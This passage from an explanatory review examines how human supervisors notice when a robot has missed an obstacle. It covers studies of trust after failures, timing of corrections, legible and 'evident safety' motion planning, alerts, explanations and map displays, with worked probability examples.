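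Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 before the first failure and 5.69 after it. It then changed little with the second and third failures, even though the robot successfully completed a puzzle between failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues took no ratings after those successful puzzles, so trust may have recovered each time, as it did in the betting study, and then fallen again.

For 18 participants the robot repeated one kind of failure, and for the other 36 it failed in three different ways. The paper's abstract states that repeating the same failure lowered trust and perceived intelligence less than different failures did, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). People did rate the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a different kind, though not after the third.

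The researchers suggest that people treat a repeated failure as a fault in one part of the robot, and varied failures as a sign that the whole system is unreliable. If that is right, supervisors might be more forgiving of a robot that always overlooks cardboard than of one that misses various objects just as often. That would be reasonable, because they would know when to watch it. But the experiment compared different visible failures, not different objects that a robot had missed.

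It also included a form of silent failure. In one of the three rounds with a failure, the robot carried on without acknowledging it, and in the other two it apologised. After wrong placements and failed grasps, participants trusted the robot significantly less when it stayed silent. Some didn't know whether to help. One, faced with the misplaced triangle, said "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". A supervisor watching a robot drive steadily towards a box might similarly doubt their own judgement, though they would have less reason to with the box in plain view.

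### Correcting a good robot and a bad one

Unlike these two studies, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* recorded when people stepped in. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the more competent robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and the less competent one in 25 per cent. In half of the failures, the robot would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes.

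The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path to the target. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could quickly tell which target the arm was heading for. Illegible motion started towards the wrong targets. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants.

People corrected the competent robot earlier. With legible motion, they stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16 per cent of the path still to go, compared with 14.8 seconds and 4 per cent for the other robot. The difference with predictable motion was similar but slightly smaller. The study reports no such difference for illegible motion. (These tests treat about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person supplied many of them, so they overstate the certainty.)

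Legible motion did not significantly improve people's decisions about whether to correct the robot, and there was no evidence that it led them to correct it earlier. There were so few people per condition that it may still have helped a little. Legible motion shows where an arm is going, but not necessarily what the robot has detected.

The published error rates suggest that people were stricter with the competent robot. They unnecessarily corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0 per cent of the poor robot's. They failed to correct 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's failures, compared with 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to distrust the poor robot. They suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

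The published figures can't all be right. Someone supervising the poorly performing robot should have faced 48 attempts that were going to fail and 16 that were going to succeed. If they failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the 48, they missed about five failures. They also left nearly all of the 16 successes alone, so failures would make up about a quarter of the attempts they didn't correct. The study reports 4.1 per cent.

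The numbers would fit if the researchers had swapped the labels of the two robots. They would also fit if the researchers had swapped the share of failures that people left uncorrected with the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. If they swapped the labels, people overlooked 11.3 per cent of the competent robot's failures and 2.8 per cent of the other robot's. If they swapped the measures, the figures are 7.1 and 4.1 per cent. In both cases, people overlooked a larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted.

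That result would also fit the theory better. An ideal supervisor overlooks a larger share of failures when failures are rare, and the drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' test were those who trusted the car most. Until someone checks the original data to see what happened, the study is poor evidence for or against the idea that distrust causes unnecessary interventions. It is also too early to follow the researchers' suggestion that a good robot might make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose to discourage unnecessary corrections.

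### Experienced supervisors wait longer

In this experiment, the arm went to the nearest hole after each correction, so people never saw where it would otherwise have gone. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment did not see the outcome either. They watched recordings of a simulated robot and could intervene once in each of four tunnels by setting a point for it to drive to, after which the recording stopped. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored with and without the person's help.

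The 11 novices, who stepped in earliest, relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to a place it had already explored. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants stepped in closer to the point where the robot was actually stuck. One intermediate participant had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced participants gave the robot time to recover, then stepped in if it was exploring inefficiently.

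The people who took over from stalled robots in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study were already familiar with controlling robots remotely. Experience may therefore affect how long people wait after a stall more than whether they notice it.

Waiting seems to have helped. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnels with help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone. Help from novices did not significantly increase the area explored (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions made things worse. In the third tunnel, the robot explored more alone than with human help, mainly because its one real error came late in the run and few participants recognised it.

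These comparisons are tentative. Only five people had substantial experience, and the analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. The overall difference in explored area was only modestly significant (p = 0.036). Novices differed from the others in where they sent the robot as well as in when they stepped in, so the extra area can't all be attributed to patience.

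Still, the pattern is what one would expect if supervisors learn by holding back. To find out that a robot often frees itself, a supervisor has to let it try or learn from someone who has. A novice who always steps in at the first stop never sees the robot recover on its own. An experienced participant remarked after one run that the robot might have recovered if they had been more patient.

Jiang and colleagues' method would allow a direct test of whether early interventions sustain distrust by hiding the robot's successes. Two groups could supervise the same simulated robots, but after each intervention only one group would see a replay of what the robot would have done without it. If early interventions do sustain distrust this way, unnecessary interventions should fall over time in the group with replays, and fall less in the other group. If the robots sometimes missed obstacles, the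 test would also have to count the failures supervisors overlooked, in case the replays made people less willing to step in.

When a robot is stuck against a tunnel wall, its supervisor can wait to see whether it recovers and lose only time. Waiting could be dangerous in a corridor if the robot has missed a box, because the supervisor may have only half a second to intervene. Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study included no missed detections, so it can't show whether experienced supervisors would recognise one sooner or wait too long.

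### Feeling sure of how the robot detects things

Experience does not always improve knowledge. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants whose rehabilitation unit used a robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms and alerted staff on their phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

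Staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot before and after a tutorial, and then every week, rating how sure they were of each answer. Two of the questions were about perception, one on how the robot detected a standing person and the other on how it detected a closed door.

The tutorial raised people's confidence even on topics it hadn't covered. On those topics, average confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of correct answers rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which was not a significant change. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given a share of 0.20.

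The researchers classed a question as unlearnable if nothing in a person's work with the robot during the five weeks would have revealed the answer. By the end, only the two questions about perception were still unlearnable, and only for staff who had not asked the robot's app for the relevant explanation. People who had spent more hours logged in to the app tended to be surer of their answers to these two questions (r = 0.30) and to be right less often (r = −0.40).

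Time spent working near the robot showed a similar but less clear pattern. On these questions, confidence averaged 0.27 among staff who had worked with the robot for up to a week and 0.45 among those who had done so for at least a month, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Both groups answered correctly at about the rate expected from guessing (0.20 and 0.17). The stronger result, based on hours of use, also needs some caution, because it comes from 67 questionnaires filled in by at most 31 people, and the time they were logged in to the app may not all have been spent using it.

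Gebellí and colleagues think staff kept their wrong ideas because nothing in their work corrected them. When the robot sends an alert, someone goes to the room and can see whether it was justified. But staff don't need to know how the robot detects a door to deal with the alert, so they can still hold a wrong theory after hundreds of correct alerts. If the robot fails to notice a standing patient, it sends no alert, and staff may never find out.

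The study did not measure trust or ask anyone to interpret the robot's motion, so it does not show that the staff would have made worse supervisors. But a supervisor who is confidently wrong about what a robot can detect will also misjudge when it should turn.

Supervisors' confidence was also a poor guide to how much they helped in the tunnels. In Jiang and colleagues' study, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above intermediates (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings, but among them, the group whose help brought no significant benefit was about as confident as the group whose help brought the most. An employer would therefore learn little about which supervisors needed more training by asking them how well they understood a robot.

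## Making a detection or a miss easier to see

Better training might help supervisors interpret a robot's motion, but engineers can also make detections and misses easier to notice. They can program the robot to move differently once it has detected an obstacle, or add a lamp, a voice or a screen to indicate what it has detected.

A robot can use any of these signals to show that it has detected a box, but not to report one that is missing from its map. The supervisor can therefore infer a missed detection only from the absence of a signal. That absence is more informative when the robot reliably signals the obstacles it does detect.

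### What a missing signal is worth

Suppose the delivery robot switches on a lamp when it has detected an obstacle in its path. Let $s$ be the share of detected obstacles for which the lamp is on by the time the robot is three metres away. If the lamp never comes on for an obstacle the robot has missed, the likelihood ratio for a dark lamp at three metres is

$$\frac{P(\text{no signal} \mid \text{missed})}{P(\text{no signal} \mid \text{detected})} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

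The table shows how likely a miss is when the lamp stays dark.

| Failure rate | Robot signals 50% of detections | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Raising $s$, the share of detections the robot signals, from 90 to 99 per cent makes a dark lamp ten times as strong as evidence of a miss, the same gain as raising it from 0 to 90 per cent. The last few per cent matter most for reliable robots. If a robot misses one obstacle in a hundred and a crash is ten times as bad as an intervention, a dark lamp justifies stepping in only if the robot signals at least about 91 per cent of its detections. If a crash is only twice as bad, the robot has to signal 99 per cent.

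The supervisor also has to know when to expect a signal. If the robot's sensors usually pick up a box at four metres, an unlit lamp at five metres doesn't indicate a miss. A single lamp also can't show which obstacle the robot has detected. If there are two boxes ahead and the robot has detected only one, the lamp still comes on, and the supervisor can't tell from it that the robot missed the other.

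A turn also signals a particular obstacle. With minimally invasive control, however, $s$ stays at zero until the last turning point. Engineers who want the robot's motion to help the supervisor have to raise $s$ earlier.

### Legible motion

Research on this began with the slightly different problem of how a robot can show where it is going. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed an influential approach in 2013, which McPherson describes and builds on. Their standard example is a robot arm reaching for one of two objects side by side. The direct path is predictable, meaning an observer who already knew the goal would expect it, but for much of the way it could lead to either object. A legible path swings out towards the correct side first, which reveals the goal sooner.

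To find such a path, Dragan and Srinivasa imagine an observer who keeps updating the probability of each goal. They then choose the path that maximises

$$\int_0^T (T-t)\, P(\text{true goal} \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, dt$$

where $T$ is the time at which the movement ends. The factor $T-t$ is largest at the start, so the path earns most by revealing the goal early.

Dragan and her colleagues called predictability and legibility "fundamentally different and often contradictory", but other researchers found that the two usually go together. McPherson's analysis accounts for both views. In it, a legible route serves the true goal well, which makes it predictable, and serves the alternative goal badly, which bends the path.

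A supervisor needs a path that shows whether the robot has detected the box. The experiment with the shape-sorting arm suggested that showing where a robot is going may not be enough.

### Evident safety

McPherson adapts the method to this purpose and calls the result evident safety. He describes the two possibilities by two costs. $J_0$ is what a path costs a robot that has missed the hazard, for example in steering effort and distance from its destination. $J_1$ is what the same path costs a robot that has detected the hazard, so it includes a penalty for going near it. The imagined observer expects low-cost paths but allows for others:

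$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{missed}) = \frac{e^{-J_0}}{Z_0}, \qquad P(\text{path} \mid \text{detected}) = \frac{e^{-J_1}}{Z_1}$$

$Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are constants that make the probabilities of all possible paths add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a miss:

$$\frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{missed})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{detected})} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\, e^{\,J_1 - J_0}$$

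A robot that has detected the hazard should make this ratio as small as possible. Since the constants are the same for every path, it only has to minimise $J_1 - J_0$. The robot also has a job to do, so McPherson gives its ordinary cost an extra weight $\alpha$ and minimises

$$(1+\alpha)\,J_1 - J_0$$

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among three paths, with the following invented costs.

| Path | $J_0$ (missed) | $J_1$ (detected) | $J_1 - J_0$ | $2J_1 - J_0$ ($\alpha = 1$) |
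|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the box | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Close pass | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wide pass | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

A robot that has detected the box and minimizes only its own cost takes the close pass, because that pass has the lowest $J_1$. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot takes the wide pass instead. This raises its cost from 3 to 3.5 but lowers the likelihood ratio of a miss by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

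There is a simpler way to see what the formula does here. If the two costs differ only by the penalty for going near the hazard, so that $J_1 = J_0 + \text{penalty}$, the objective becomes

$$\alpha J_0 + (1+\alpha)\,\text{penalty}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the robot drives as if the hazard were twice as bad as it is, and with $\alpha = 0.25$, five times as bad. McPherson and colleagues' Conservative team used a crude version of the same idea by treating obstacles as twice their real size.

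### What McPherson showed, and for whom

The main technical advance is that the constants drop out, which avoids having to add up the probabilities of every path the robot could take. Dragan and Srinivasa could avoid this sum for an arm that moves freely in any direction, but their shortcut doesn't work for a car, which can't move sideways. An earlier attempt to make motorway driving legible was too slow to use on the road. McPherson proves that, with the usual gradient-based planning methods, the work in each step of his calculation grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem than the combined work of one step on each of the two ordinary planning problems. Engineers can therefore use the planning software they already have, although the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular robot can calculate its path in time.

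McPherson simulated a vehicle that had to reach a destination while keeping away from a hazard. It moved at a constant 3 units per second, as in the supervision experiment. When he added the penalty in the ordinary way, the vehicle stayed a little further from the hazard, but its path looked much like that of a vehicle that ignored the hazard. With the evident-safety objective, the vehicle was obviously avoiding the hazard.

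The example may make the method look better than it is. The penalty keeps falling as the vehicle gets farther from the hazard, so the vehicle gains by swinging out even where it is already well clear. The size of the detour is also hard to judge, because the dissertation's text and figure caption give different positions for the hazard.

McPherson reports no test with people in his two chapters on the method. He proves that if any path would convince an observer that the robot isn't ignoring the hazard, the path with the lowest $J_1 - J_0$ will. The proof applies only to observers who fit his model, which means they compare exactly two explanations and know both costs. He accepts that real people may use rules of thumb instead. The closest evidence from people is that they made fewer unnecessary interventions with the Conservative team, which used a simpler controller.

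The model also leaves out the observer's prior beliefs. These beliefs don't change which path is the best evidence. But the supervisor of a robot that often fails needs a clearer sign of detection, so a less reliable robot should use a smaller $\alpha$.

McPherson suggests recalculating the path at intervals, with a small $\alpha$ at first and a larger one later. The robot then swings out early, while the supervisor is still deciding whether it has detected the obstacle, and drives efficiently once the detection is clear.

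Limited space can prevent a robot from swinging wide. When McPherson calculated paths to five targets in a row, the paths to the two outer targets swung wide, but the neighbouring targets left no room for the inner paths to do the same. On those paths, the robot moved sharply to one side at the start and then drove straight. A robot in a cluttered corridor has a similar difficulty, since swinging away from one box may look like heading for another.

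### Acting out a limitation

After some failures, the robot has information that it can pass on. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) studied a robot arm that can't finish a task, for example because a cup is too heavy to lift. If the arm stops, an observer may not understand what it was trying to do or what went wrong. Kwon and colleagues made the rest of the robot's body perform the movement that its hand can't make, so the elbow rises while the gripper stays on the cup.

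To find this movement automatically, their program looks for a smooth, collision-free motion that minimises

$$\sum_{b} d\big(\Delta_b,\; x_d - x_f\big)$$

Here $x_f$ is the point where the hand is stuck and $x_d$ is where it should have gone, so $x_d - x_f$ is the movement it can't make. $\Delta_b$ is the movement of another body part $b$, such as the elbow, the shoulder or the base. The function $d$ decreases as the two movements match more closely in direction and as the body part moves further.

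Kwon and colleagues tested five tasks: lifting the heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. For each task, 24 people watched videos online. Twelve saw the new movement repeated three times, and the other twelve saw the robot back away and try again three times. In the first group, 95 per cent picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60 per cent in the second. The first group also ranked the correct cause higher among five options, placing it second on average (1.98), while the second group placed it third (3.02).

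This method can't reveal a missed detection. The program needs two inputs, where the robot got stuck and what it was trying to do, and a robot driving towards a box it hasn't detected isn't stuck. Kwon and colleagues say that their method can't express failures of perception. None of the wrong causes they offered participants involved the robot failing to detect something, so the study doesn't show whether people would confuse a locked cabinet with a perception failure.

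A robot that clearly shows when it is stuck might still help the supervisor in the corridor indirectly, because the supervisor has one less reason to wonder whether an odd stop means that the robot's sensors have failed.

### Alerts that miss the miss

Supervisors of several robots often rely on alerts because they can't watch every robot at once. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices watched three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its route at a 15-degree angle. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already sent it back to its route. In some rounds a warning icon appeared beside a drifting robot's name, while in the others participants could see the drift only on the map.

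The analysis covered 21 people. With six robots, the warnings reduced the median number of complete stops per round from two to zero, and participants corrected drifting robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner, but the number of stops did not differ significantly. Participants also found it less tiring to pick out the information they needed with warnings.

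Two seconds would greatly help a supervisor who otherwise has half a second to act. But these alerts compare the robot's position with its planned route. In an obstacle course, a robot that has failed to detect a box stays on its route until it hits the box, so no alert would appear. A supervisor who had learned to look for alerts might then be worse off than one without them. The system could also give false alerts, because a robot leaves its planned route when it swerves round a box it has detected.

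A robot cannot report an object it has not detected, so an alert for missed detections would need a second source of information, such as a camera on the corridor's ceiling. If that camera detected a box that was missing from the robot's map, software could warn the supervisor. The two sources would have to fail in different situations, however, because a ceiling camera with the same recognition software might miss the same box.

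### Explaining a failure before it happens

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot can help people understand a failure by explaining it early. The robot collected screws and placed them in a tray called a caddy, while an experimenter interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving the bin or putting the caddy out of reach. In one version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive version, it waited until an action failed and then named that action. In the proactive version, its software kept checking assumptions, such as that the caddy was within reach, and the robot spoke as soon as one was false.

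Each of 186 people watched three videos online and chose the cause of the failure from a list. The three videos each had a different version and a different kind of interference. The table gives the share of people who chose correctly.

| What went wrong | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

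When the robot detected the caddy but couldn't reach it, and gave no explanation, 40 per cent of viewers thought it had failed to detect the caddy. People can therefore suspect a missed detection where there is none, at least when the experimenters list that as a possible answer.

A poor explanation can make people more likely to infer a perception failure that did not happen. When the bin was empty, 5 per cent of those who heard no explanation thought it held screws that the robot had failed to detect, compared with 52 per cent of those who heard the reactive explanation. This was probably because of its wording, which followed the pattern "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". That is true of an empty bin, but it sounds like a fault in the robot's vision.

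Proactive explanations depend on the assumptions that engineers have thought to check. A robot that expects to find a screw and doesn't can report the problem, because the screw is part of its plan. But if the robot misses an unexpected box in a corridor, the map looks the same as it would if the corridor were empty, and every assumption on the list still seems to hold. If someone had entered the box on the map beforehand, the robot could report that it had failed to find it.

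A robot can sometimes report that its sensing has become unreliable, even though it can't report what it has missed. LeMasurier and colleagues' software checked, among other things, whether the data from the robot's head camera were up to date. A delivery robot could use a similar check to detect a frozen or blocked camera, then stop and ask for help instead of failing silently. The check wouldn't help if the camera worked but the software didn't recognise cardboard.

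### Showing people what the robot has detected

A display of the robot's map lets the supervisor compare the map with the actual surroundings, which the robot can't do. A supervisor who sees a box in the corridor but not on the display can conclude that the robot has missed it, without having to interpret any motion.

*Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) tested how well people notice errors that the robot hasn't detected. Visitors to a technology museum in Vienna arranged six objects, such as a tape measure and a bottle of glue, on a shelf. The robot Pepper scanned the shelf and reported each object's location in speech, in a picture on its tablet, or both. The analysis covers 31 people, who each tried all three versions.

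The researchers used real errors from a working detection program, which missed about 9 per cent of the objects that were at least partly visible. Missed objects were the most common error (69 cases), followed by reports of objects that weren't there (7) and wrong positions (4).

In the study, people correctly judged whether the robot had made a detection error in 90.3 per cent of the 93 interactions, but many of those interactions contained no such error. Participants correctly identified the errors in 31 (79 per cent) of the 39 interactions that had at least one. In seven of those 31, they had told the robot that its report was correct and mentioned the error only later, on a questionnaire. Some people may have noticed an error but not thought it worth correcting because it had no consequences.

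Five of the nine misjudgements happened when the robot only spoke. In one case, everything the robot said was true, but it left out three of the six objects, and the participant still confirmed that its report was correct. A missed object is hard to notice in a spoken list because the listener has to remember what they heard and work out what is missing. A picture stays in view, so people can compare it with the shelf. Of the 31 participants, 23 preferred to have both speech and a picture, and only one preferred speech alone. Nine misjudgements are too few, though, to establish which version works best.

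In some interactions, participants reported one missing object and overlooked another. This matters when designing a display for a corridor with many obstacles, because a supervisor who has spotted one missing object may stop looking for others.

The museum task was much easier than supervising a moving robot. Participants had placed the objects themselves, knew that there were six, and could take their time, since a scan alone took about ten seconds. The study shows that untrained people can find missed detections when they can see both the scene and the robot's report. It does not show that they can do so in the second or two before a collision.

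It also suggests that a display could help supervisors learn over time what a robot tends to miss. Eleven of the 24 people whose interviews the researchers analysed said they had tested the robot, for instance by hiding one object behind another to see whether it would still find it. A supervisor with a display could run similar tests with cardboard boxes before the robot starts work, instead of waiting for a crash. Such tests can mislead, however. One participant had left a reel of solder beside the shelf, and the robot reported it as being on the shelf. The participant concluded that the robot always looks for the same set of objects and reports them as being on the shelf whether they are there or not. The robot actually made the error because the researchers had defined the shelf area slightly too wide.

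### Distance and distraction

Signals that use motion can make the robot's journey longer, but not always by much. Suppose the delivery robot needs to be one metre to the side by the time it reaches the box. If it starts moving over five metres away and drives diagonally, it travels 10 centimetres further than it would driving straight ahead. If it waits until it is two metres away, it travels 24 centimetres further. These figures exclude the time it takes to turn and the return to its original line. With the earlier start, the robot has already moved 10 centimetres sideways after half a second, when it is still about four and a half metres from the box.

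An early turn therefore reduces efficiency only slightly if the robot passes the box at the same distance as before. A wide berth reduces it more, and McPherson and colleagues' more cautious vehicles combined one with their early turns. For a robot in an open corridor, engineers could first try an early but modest shift. A robot whose sensors detect boxes only at two metres can't shift early.

Screens take supervisors' attention away from the robots. Bahodi and colleagues found that people tended to fixate on explicit alerts. The risk is greater for drivers, as the San Antonio crash showed.

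Projecting the information onto the scene could reduce this problem, because people could see the signal and the obstacle together. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, Ngo (2024) had a robot explain failures in a block-sorting task by looking at the block, moving its arm, projecting an image onto the table or speaking. One of the failures was a hallucinated block. The projections had much the same effect as the gestures, and people found speech closest to the way a human would explain a failure. But Ngo measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they noticed errors sooner, and a robot cannot use a projector to point out a block it has missed.

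### When the signal itself is wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that the robot never signals an obstacle it has missed. Suppose instead that its display wrongly shows the obstacle in 5 per cent of misses, and correctly shows it in 99 per cent of detections. If the robot misses one obstacle in five, the probability of a miss when the display shows the obstacle is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 1.2\%$$

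At a probability of 1.2 per cent, the supervisor can leave the robot alone if the obstacle is a cardboard box. If the obstacle is a child, and a collision is at least as bad as a hundred interventions, the supervisor should still step in unless they can safely wait for better evidence.

People may not draw this distinction. A supervisor who gets used to a good display may stop watching how the robot moves. Suppose a supervisor without a display catches 60 per cent of missed detections. With one, they catch 90 per cent of the misses that the display reveals but none of those in which it wrongly shows the obstacle. If it is wrong in 5 per cent of misses, they catch about 86 per cent overall. If it is wrong in more than a third, they would do better without it. (These numbers are invented too, and none of the studies of alerts, explanations and displays described here measured how people respond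 to a false sign of detection.)

How often a display is wrong depends partly on where in the robot's software it gets its information. In the automated car whose tracker kept a stopped car on record through nine missed detections, a display connected to the tracker would have shown the stopped car throughout. A display connected directly to the detector would have revealed the problem at the first miss, but it would also have flickered whenever the detector briefly lost an object. A supervisor who sees many harmless gaps will learn to ignore them.

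Another weakness of a display connected to the detector is that the planner may not use the detector's output. This may have happened in the San Antonio crash. If it did, an accurate dashboard picture of the stopped Honda would have been dangerous, because it would have suggested to the supervisor that the car would respond to the Honda.

A turn away from an obstacle is harder to produce by mistake than a box on a display. The sensors, planner and steering must all work for a robot to move aside at the right place, so the turn is evidence that all three are working. McPherson similarly argues that no other signal will convince people of a robot's intentions if the robot isn't acting on them. Motion is less precise than a display, though, because a robot may also turn for a phantom object or a bend in its route. A display can show which obstacle the robot has detected several metres before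 it needs to turn, and the turn can then confirm that the robot is acting on that detection. If the box appears on the display but the robot drives past the point where it should have turned, the supervisor has a reason to step in that neither signal would have given alone.
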